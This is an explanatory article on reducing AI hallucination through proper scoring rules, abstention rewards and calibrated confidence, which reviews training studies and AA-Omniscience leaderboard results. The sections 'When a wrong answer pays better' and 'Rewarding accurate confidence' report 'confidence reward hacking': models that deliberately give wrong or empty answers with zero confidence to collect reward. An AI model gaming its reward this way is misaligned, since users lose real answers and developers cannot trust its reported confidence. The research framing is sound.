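The model's stated confidence, q, affects its average penalty only through the term (q − p)², where p is its actual confidence. That term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model minimizes its average penalty only by reporting honestly. A model that is 70% sure has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

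The remaining term, p(1 − p), is the penalty a model receives even when it reports its confidence honestly. It is largest at 50% and falls to zero at either end, so the Brier score also rewards a model for separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Cautious, which gets 45 of its 60 answers right, would have an average penalty of about 0.19 if it gave 75% confidence to all of them. If it instead gave 90% confidence to half of them and 60% to the other half, and was right at those rates, its average penalty would fall to about 0.17.

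The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −log(q) for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the average is

−p log(q) − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the slope of this expression as q changes is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when it is above, so the penalty is lowest at q = p. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident errors.

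| Stated confidence | Brier penalty if right | Brier penalty if wrong | Logarithmic penalty if right | Logarithmic penalty if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Next-word training already uses the logarithmic score, extended from two outcomes to the whole vocabulary, so it rewards honest predictions about text rather than about the world. If 80% of the documents that mention breaking a mirror continue with a warning of seven years of bad luck, a model scores best by giving that continuation a probability of 80%, regardless of whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

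A model can predict an unknown birthday honestly, by spreading its probability over every date, and still state a false date when it generates text. To reward honesty about whether an answer is true, training has to score the model's confidence in that answer.

### One reward for every threshold

The threshold approach and the probability approach are closely related. Suppose that a model states its confidence q, and that the threshold t could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Abstaining earns t, a correct answer 1 and an error 0. The model answers whenever q is greater than t. Its average score over all thresholds has two parts:

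1. A share q of the thresholds lie below its confidence. It answers at each of them and earns y, which adds qy.
2. At the thresholds from q to 1 it abstains and earns t, which adds (1 − q²)/2.

The total is qy + (1 − q²)/2. Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the total can be rearranged as

½(1 + y − (q − y)²)

Apart from the constants, this is y − (q − y)², or correctness minus the Brier score. Rewarding a model this way is therefore equivalent to testing it at every threshold and averaging the results. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived the same reward from scores that range from −1 to 1.

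The derivation also shows why exaggerating confidence lowers a model's score. If a model is 60% sure but claims 90%, its behaviour changes only at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. At those thresholds, it answers and earns 0.6 points on average, when it could have earned between 0.6 and 0.9 by abstaining. It loses an average of 0.15 points at these thresholds, which make up 30% of the total, so its overall loss is 0.045 points, or half of (0.9 − 0.6)².

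Giving some thresholds more weight than others produces other scoring rules. Wu and colleagues obtain a form of the logarithmic score by giving most weight to thresholds near 0, where a model should guess even when unsure, and near 1, where it should answer only if almost certain. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means deciding how often users will face each level of risk.

A reward for training also has to make the model want to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, raise the worry that a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and collect a perfect Brier score. They prove that with correctness minus the Brier score it has nothing to gain by this. An honest model with a probability p of being right earns on average

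p − p(1 − p) = p²

This increases with p, so a better answer always scores higher. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, less than any honest attempt with some chance of being correct.

Training a model on correctness minus the Brier score does not, however, teach it to abstain. A guess at an unknown birthday earns an average of 1/365², slightly more than zero, so the best policy is to name a date and state a confidence of 0.3%. This is not a hallucination, because the model does not assert the date confidently, but the OpenAI preprint notes that such statements sound unnatural. An application could hide every answer below a chosen confidence, which Kalai and colleagues think may often be preferable, particularly for users who ignore low-confidence warnings.

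### When a wrong answer pays better

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score breaks the guarantee, even though both are proper. The reward is then 1 + log(q) for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model that honestly states 20% confidence receives −0.61 if right and −0.22 if wrong, so the wrong answer earns a higher reward. This happens at any stated confidence below 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

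The temptation to give up extends much further than 27%. An honest model earns on average

p + p log(p) + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at 27% and stays below zero until p reaches about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of almost 0% earns almost exactly zero. The model therefore does better by throwing away any answer that it is less than 65% sure of. The table compares the average reward for an honest attempt under three schemes, in all of which a deliberate error with 0% confidence earns zero.

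| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness minus logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Doubling the weight on the Brier score creates the same problem for answers with less than a 50% chance of being right. Increasing the reward for calibration to make a model more honest could therefore make it stop trying on hard questions.

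Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and observed it in small models during training. They prove that a reward avoids the problem only if it is a weighted average of threshold scores, plus constants that do not favour wrong answers. In practice, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence the model may state. If the reward is correctness minus the Brier score, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, so the difference is never negative.

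The logarithmic score can meet this condition too if a developer reduces its weight and sets a minimum stated confidence. With a weight of 1/log(202), or about 0.19, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at any confidence of 1/203 or higher. Damani and colleagues give a similar condition for other rules. At any given confidence, the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for being correct. Without a minimum confidence, the logarithmic score fails because this excess grows to infinity as confidence approaches zero.

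A model that discards an answer doesn't have to invent a false one. Some of the models that Tan and colleagues trained replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the grader marked as wrong, though for a user it is an honest abstention. The logarithmic reward had in effect set a threshold of 65%, which might suit some purposes, but the developer had not chosen it. The reward also doesn't favor "Unknown" over a made-up name, so a developer who wants abstentions should score them separately.

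### What the scores depend on

All these rules need someone to decide whether an answer is right. Suppose that a grader accepts every true answer but also one false answer in five. A model with a 70% chance of being right then has a 76% chance of receiving the point, so it should answer even when the stated threshold is 75%. In general, a grader that accepts a share a of false answers lowers the real threshold from t to

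(t − a)/(1 − a)

which in this case is about 69%. The same grader would make a stated probability misleading. The model would earn most by reporting its chance of satisfying the grader, just as next-word training makes it report what an author is likely to write. For SimpleQA, which has short answers that people have already checked, the problem is small. For a long report on an obscure subject, the developer may have no reliable grader at all.

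Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out much of what people say. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess", and the OpenAI preprint adds that a biography may contain one small error or twenty. Stated probabilities are hard to apply to unanswerable questions. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or speculate with near-zero confidence and explain what is missing.

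Users rarely state a threshold, so even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly needs a sensible default for ordinary questions. An open-rubric test doesn't measure whether it has one. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated rule are more realistic. Tests built from such questions could check whether a model recognises that a mistake about a lift's capacity matters more than one about an acronym, if the designers could agree on how much harm each error does.

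How well a threshold works also depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. A model that is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer at a threshold of 75%, and will lose an average of 0.6 points per answer instead of gaining 0.2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. A developer might similarly need a stricter threshold for subjects on which a model is overconfident.

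Proper scoring rewards a model for correcting such overconfidence, but it doesn't supply facts the model was never taught. If the reward is correctness minus the Brier score, a model that has learned nobody's birthday does best by giving every date it names a confidence of 0.3%, which is honest but still leaves 364 out of 365 answers wrong.

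## What happens when models are trained to abstain or state confidence

Researchers have tried to train models to express uncertainty by changing the example answers they imitate or the rewards they receive. These methods overlap, because adding "I don't know" to the example answers changes the data, but next-word training on those answers also rewards the model for abstaining.

Comparing the results requires more than one measure, because a model can lower its error rate by abstaining more, and can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Few studies measure over-abstention directly, but a drop in correct answers is a rough sign of it. Most studies report calibration as expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. A value of 0.03 means confidence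 is off by three percentage points on average.

### Adding "I am unsure" to the examples

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set once. They added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it had not, then fine-tuned the model on these labelled answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same correct answers without the added sentence. The models had 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and are now very old.

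The main measure was average precision, which is high when ranking a model's answers by confidence puts the correct ones first. It also rises with accuracy, so it does not isolate how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On subjects left out of the training set, R-Tuning raised the largest model's average precision from 64% to 77% on short factual questions and from 67% to 77% on MMLU. It did little for the smallest model, and it lowered the mid-sized model's score on the factual questions from 78% to 75%.

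A variant of R-Tuning labelled the training examples without checking the model's answers against the correct ones. The model answered each question ten times, and the half of the questions on which its answers varied most got the label "I am unsure". In all 12 comparisons, the resulting model had higher average precision than an ordinary fine-tuned model whose confidence was measured by the agreement among ten answers to each test question. Training can therefore make a single answer provide some of the information about a model's uncertainty that otherwise requires repeated answers.

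The largest R-Tuned model also declined to answer at least 95% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable ones, compared with 12% or less after ordinary fine-tuning. But these sets contained no answerable questions, so they couldn't show whether the model declines too readily. The accuracy figures can't show this either, because Zhang and colleagues counted only the questions the model answered.

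In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter version of R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if all were wrong, replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". Across four sets of factual questions, this reduced the error rate of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters from 61% to 11%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from 23% to 10%.

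The R-Tuned model also abstained needlessly on grade-school mathematics. It abstained on 91% of the problems and solved 2%, although the original model had solved 83%. It had apparently learned to say "I don't know" to any question in an unfamiliar form, whether or not it could work out the answer.

Part of that damage came from the format of the examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on short correct answers, with no abstentions, also reduced the share of solved problems to 16%, probably because the model stopped reasoning step by step. When Wei and colleagues used the model's own written reasoning as examples, some of it ending in "I don't know", the model still solved 80% of the problems. But this method did not reliably reduce errors. On the factual questions, it lowered Qwen's error rate to 48% but raised a Llama 3.1 model's from 53% to 57%.

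### Leaving out facts the model does not know

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent hallucination without teaching abstention. In a small first experiment, they trained a base Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to write biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 others. An automatic checker split each biography into single claims and checked whether Wikipedia supported each one.

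The model wrote one set of training biographies from memory and another with the help of retrieved documents. On the test, 55% of its claims had support when it used documents, compared with 39% when it wrote from memory. Yet training a model to imitate the biographies written with documents made it less accurate than training it to imitate those written from memory, with 35.7% of its claims supported compared with 37.9%.

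Preference training widened the gap. When the model wrote both the preferred and rejected biographies from memory, and the checker decided which was better, 41.6% of its claims after training were supported. When the preferred biographies came from the version with documents and the rejected ones from memory, 23.5% were supported, and false claims rose from 21 to 35 per biography.

Training on text that matched the model's knowledge helped, even though more of that text was false. This is evidence against the simplest version of the data explanation, in which truer training text makes a more truthful model. It also fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that learning new facts in fine-tuning does harm.

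In their full method, Lin and colleagues applied this to general instructions. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model sort the instructions by whether they called for facts. For the factual ones, they replaced the human-written example answers with answers from the base model. They kept the human answers for everything else, such as requests for stories. They then used DPO, a form of preference training, with some pairs of answers ranked by general quality and others by the share of claims that a fact-checker supported.

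The model made 28.5 false claims per biography, down from 35.0 after the same two stages without these changes, and correct claims rose from 24.6 to 25.9. It followed instructions about as well as it did without the changes. But it made about twice as many false claims as the base model, which made 13.5 per biography when given five examples. Much of that difference comes from length, since the base model also made only 15.3 correct claims.

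### Preferring the more accurate answer

The ranking stage of FLAME builds on factuality tuning, which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues developed on 7-billion-parameter Llama models in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They sampled several answers to each prompt, scored each one for truthfulness, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in every pair. The training prompts were requests for biographies of 296 people and questions about 150 medical conditions, and the test prompts covered other people and conditions.

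One way of scoring truthfulness was to check claims against Wikipedia. The other was to turn each claim into a question, have a model answer it 20 times, and use the share of answers that agreed as the score. This second method supplies no outside facts, so any gain from it must come from signals that models already contain.

Factuality tuning reduced the error rate by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions compared with Meta's chat version of Llama 2. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, only the version that used Wikipedia produced both more correct claims and fewer false ones, though the version without outside facts came close.

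A model can also earn this kind of preference by writing less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that when models are trained with DPO on long answers, the more factual answer in a pair tends to be the shorter one because it leaves out doubtful statements, and training then makes the model's answers much shorter. A low error rate on long answers therefore means little without a count of the correct claims.

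Training for factuality can also make a model less useful. When Lin and colleagues trained their larger model only on preferences for factual answers, false claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 23.9, but correct claims also fell, from 21.1 to 19.8. A judge preferred this model's responses to those of the conventionally trained model only 41% of the time.

### Rewarding "I don't know" more than an error

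In their main experiment, Wei and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. For comparison, they trained other copies with a binary reward that gave −1 for abstentions as well as errors.

The training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The binary reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, so the model doesn't learn to prefer abstaining over answering wrongly. Under the three-way reward, an abstention scores above average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. Training therefore encourages the model to abstain on questions it gets wrong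 more often than right, and this set of questions changes as the model improves.

The models were trained on only one set of factual questions, CRAG. The table shows averages, in percent, over CRAG and three other sets, all answered without access to documents.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
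| Imitating correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Llama abstained about equally often after R-Tuning and after training with the three-way reward. But with the three-way reward, its share of correct answers was 11 points higher and its share of wrong answers was 13 points lower, so it was much better at abstaining on the questions it would have got wrong.

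The fairest comparison is between the two rewards, which differ only in the score for abstaining. The three-way reward removed 68% of Llama's errors and 16% of its correct answers. For Qwen, it removed 82% of errors and 35% of correct answers. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier, these results correspond to a confidence signal with an AUROC of about 0.85 for Llama and 0.82 for Qwen. Both are near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in other studies. The models apparently learned to act on most of the signal they had, but there is no sign that the reward gave them a much better one.

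Training with the three-way reward also carried over to mathematics better than R-Tuning did. The model solved 84.6% of the grade-school problems, slightly more than before this training, and its error rate fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

Changing the reward for abstaining changed how cautious the models were, as the theory predicts. The next table shows Llama's results on CRAG when it could read retrieved documents. The threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the reward for abstaining.

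| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed more than a quarter of the errors and hardly any correct answers. Raising it from 50% to 75% removed more correct answers than errors.

The method depends heavily on the grader. In the main experiments, another language model graded the answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. A likely reason is that the check rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so answering rarely earned a point.

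Larger models gained less. With the three-way reward, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model's average error rate across the four sets fell by about a quarter, from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. The original model already abstained on about a fifth of the questions, so it had less room to improve.

Two methods from October 2026 refine this kind of reward. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models that answer from retrieved documents, reports that a substantial share of wrong answers have high confidence. It therefore penalises confident errors more than hesitant ones, and adjusts the reward for abstaining based on the results of the model's other attempts at the same question. He et al. train a model to follow whatever confidence target the user sets. They report that this is feasible for models of several sizes, but they had to change the reward gradually to keep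 training stable.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model trained to state its confidence doesn't need to abstain. Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, with correctness minus the Brier score as the reward. This reward is highest when the model gives the best answer with an honest probability. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

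The researchers trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question but removed one or both of the necessary ones from two-thirds of the questions, so that it would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics.

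| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other subjects: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward almost eliminated miscalibration and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model trained with the binary reward nearly always stated a confidence above 90%, so its confidence scores were useless for finding errors.

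The model trained with the binary reward still had information about which of its answers were likely to be correct. When Damani and colleagues used the probability of its answer's tokens instead of its stated confidence, the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, slightly better than the stated confidence of the model trained with the new reward. On other subjects, the token probabilities did worse (0.60 against 0.68). So on familiar questions, the new reward mainly taught the model to state information that its token probabilities already contained.

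The average for other subjects includes some poor results. On SimpleQA, the model got 12% of the questions right and its confidence was off by 34 points on average, which at such a low accuracy must be mostly overconfidence. Its Brier score was 0.24, worse than the 0.11 it would have scored by giving 12% confidence for every answer. On an easy set of common-sense questions, it was underconfident. The model trained with the binary reward looked better calibrated there only because it always gave near-certain confidence and was usually right.

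The improvement was also smaller for a newer model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23, and its AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained only the model's stated confidence. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters answered a trivia question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The paper used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the ratings, with the logarithmic score as the reward. Because training did not adjust the answers, the model could not learn to increase its reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

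Calibration error on new trivia questions fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions, the same model's calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but its AUROC reached only 0.66. On common-sense questions, calibration did not improve (0.28 before and 0.29 after), although the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

The difference between 0.86 and 0.66 matters when the ratings are used to hide doubtful answers. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, a cutoff that hides a quarter of the correct answers would also hide about 80% of the errors with the trivia ratings and about 47% with the medical ratings.

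Damani and colleagues found an even clearer case of calibration without discrimination. They started from the model trained with the binary reward and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that training with the binary reward had made the model a poor starting point. When they applied the Brier reward to the whole output, including the answer, the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

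They also compared their method with a three-way reward that gave half a point for abstaining. When they told the model trained this way never to abstain and asked for its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31, only slightly better than with the binary reward. Learning when to abstain involves only one threshold, and evidently does not teach a model to state accurate probabilities.

Training can also cause odd behavior unrelated to confidence. Damani and colleagues trained one version on mathematics after a short round of example analyses, and its accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%. They read its output and found that it often reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then gave an apparently random number as its final answer. Adding one sentence to the prompt to warn against this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

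### Does stated confidence match behaviour?

Researchers can check a stated probability against the facts or against the answers the model gives when asked the same question again. Yona and colleagues propose the second standard. They call errors that a model repeats with confidence, which would pass this test, "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix.

Damani and colleagues ran two such tests on their model. In one, they had the model analyse the same answer several times, and its stated confidence usually changed little. In the other, they had the model answer each question repeatedly and added up its average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%.

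On HotpotQA, the model's confidence in competing answers added up to close to 100%. On other subjects the total was often higher, so the model was giving substantial confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The model trained with the binary reward did much worse. Training on correctness minus the Brier score therefore brings a model's stated confidence closer to how it actually answers, most reliably on the kind of question used in training.

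The model's stated confidence was consistent enough that, when it answered a question many times, weighting each answer by its confidence picked the right one more often than a majority vote. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the same reward to confidence stated during the model's reasoning as well as at the end.

The models in both of these confidence experiments answer every question, even when they state low confidence. Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model of this kind will give false answers to questions beyond its knowledge. Those answers will mainly mislead users who do not see the stated confidence or who ignore it.

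### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Training that rewards only correct answers can undo a model's learned abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, such as those with missing details, false premises or unknown answers. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of reasoning training.

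These models date from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning fine-tuning changes both the data and the reward, so the average does not separate their effects. The result is consistent with the controlled experiment in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, in which rewarding only correct answers to solvable problems sharply reduced abstention.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, the fault is in how the models use this information, which a different reward could change.

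### Comparing the interventions

The table compares each method's result with that of the most relevant alternative. The rows are not a ranking because the starting points, tests and measures differ.

| Method | Compared with | Correct | Wrong | Stated confidence | On other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (new example answers), Qwen2.5 7B, Wei and colleagues | No extra training | 22.7% → 9.8% | 61.4% → 11.3% | Not trained | Abstained on 91% of mathematics problems |
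| FLAME (new example answers and preferences), Llama 2 70B, Lin and colleagues | The usual two stages | 24.6 → 25.9 claims per biography | 35.0 → 28.5 claims | Not trained | False claims on other factual instructions 34.6 → 25.5 |
| Factuality tuning (new preferences), Llama 2 7B, Tian and colleagues | Meta's chat model | Rose against ordinary fine-tuning | Error rate down 58% on biographies | Not trained | Separate training for biographies and medicine |
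| Three-way reward, Llama 3.1 8B, Wei and colleagues | Binary reward | 36.7% → 31.0% | 63.3% → 20.5% | Not trained | Mathematics errors 16.3% → 12.7%, against no extra training |
| Correctness minus Brier, Qwen2.5 7B, Damani and colleagues | Binary reward | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37.0% → 37.9% | Calibration error 0.37 → 0.03 | Calibration error 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Logarithmic reward on confidence only, Llama 3 8B, Bani-Harouni and colleagues | No extra training | 63.1% → 63.1% | 36.9% → 36.9% | Calibration error 0.35 → 0.02 | Medical questions 0.45 → 0.11 |

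Changing the reward has the better record on short questions. It either removed most errors while losing a moderate number of correct answers, or left the answers unchanged and made the stated confidence much more accurate. Studies of long answers mostly count true and false claims, and provide little evidence about whether a model admits doubt.

Two of the studies come close to comparing data with rewards directly. Lin and colleagues compared four versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model, one with neither of their two changes, two with one change each, and one with both. Each figure is the average number of false claims per response.

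| Example answers to factual instructions | Preference pairs | Biographies | Other factual instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | General quality | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| Written by people | General quality and factual accuracy | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| Written by the base model | General quality | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| Written by the base model | General quality and factual accuracy | 28.5 | 25.5 |

Each change alone removed roughly a sixth of the false claims, or slightly less. Together they did clearly better on the general instructions, but on biographies they removed hardly more false claims than the new examples alone. This comparison doesn't favor either explanation. The new examples were meant to match what the model knew rather than to be more accurate, so they weren't cleaner data in the ordinary sense.

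The small experiment with biographies did use more accurate examples. Training the model to imitate them instead of its own biographies lowered the share of supported claims by about two percentage points, while adding preferences for accuracy raised it by about four. This favours changing the reward, but it is one experiment on an old 7-billion-parameter model.

Wei and colleagues also combined the two approaches by listing the training questions on which all 256 attempts had failed and rewarding abstentions on them. With the binary reward, this reduced Llama's average error rate from 47.7% to 38.3% when it could read documents. The three-way reward, which already scored abstentions above errors, reduced the rate to 18.8% without the list, and adding the list made no difference.

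The comparison with R-Tuning isolates the effect of the reward less well, because reinforcement learning also changes the training examples. The model learns from its own latest answers, which always match its current knowledge, while R-Tuning uses a fixed set of examples. Preference training on fixed pairs left Llama with an error rate of 51%. Refreshing the pairs for three rounds lowered it to 32%, although a fourth round raised it to 43%. Some of the advantage credited to the reward may therefore come from fresh examples.

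None of these trials changed the pretraining text, so none compares a cleaner corpus with a better reward. To make that comparison, researchers would need to pretrain at least two base models, one on ordinary text and one on corrected text, then train one copy of each with a binary reward and another with a three-way reward.

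## What released models and leaderboards show

Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a cause of hallucination, but it can test whether missing facts are the whole explanation. If they are, models that have learned equally many facts should make about equally many errors, and those that have learned the most should make the fewest.

### How AA-Omniscience scores answers

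The check requires a test that counts errors and abstentions separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues built one for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and describe it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). One reason they give for building it is the OpenAI preprint's argument that most tests reward guessing. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has one short answer, such as the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. Models cannot search the web and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

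Another model marks each response as correct, partially correct, wrong or not attempted. Two scores follow from the counts:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score subtracts one point for each error, which sets the correctness threshold at 50%. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch because only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty.

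The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, which differs from the share of its answers that are false. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had a rate of 26%, while xAI's Grok 4 had a rate of 64%. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly (26% of the remaining 84%), while Grok 4 answered 39% correctly and about 39% wrongly. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 58% of Haiku's answers were false, compared with 50% of Grok's, so Haiku was slightly less reliable when it did answer.

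The rate also cannot detect over-abstention, since a model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero. It is most useful alongside accuracy.

### Knowing more and guessing less

The table shows results from the original version of the test. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two figures. Those figures come from Jackson and colleagues for the 2025 models, and from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) for the rest.

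| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 59% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 63% | 19% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | 50% | 8% | 15% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 made about ten more errors per 100 questions because it abstained less often. GPT-5.6 Sol got far more questions right than GPT-5, so it made fewer errors even though it hardly ever abstained on the rest. More knowledge therefore reduces errors, even in a model that guesses at nearly everything it does not know.

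GPT-6 Astra made about 19 fewer errors per 100 questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it guessed less. Its higher accuracy would have removed only about four of those errors if its hallucination rate had stayed the same as its predecessor's. The other 15 were avoided because it gave wrong answers to a smaller share of the questions it didn't get right.

Google's models changed even more. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. It must therefore have answered about 53% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Argon gave about three fewer correct answers per 100 questions and over 30 fewer wrong ones.

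In earlier 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, while a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and drops those that had become too easy or were public. The next table uses figures from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the company's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy, Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate and all the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they are approximate.

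| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 70% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, although Fable gave 20 more correct answers per 100 questions and about 20 more wrong ones. Carbon gave ten fewer correct answers than Fable and about 17 fewer wrong ones, so Fable is better if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

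Hallucination rates from the two versions of the test can't be compared directly. Argon's rate was 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones, whereas GPT-6 Astra's was nearly the same on both, at 51% and 50%.

The newest OpenAI models guess more than GPT-6 Astra did. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model.

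Anthropic and Google have almost swapped places in a year. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate. Anthropic now leads on accuracy, and Google has the two models with the lowest hallucination rates.

### What could explain the spread

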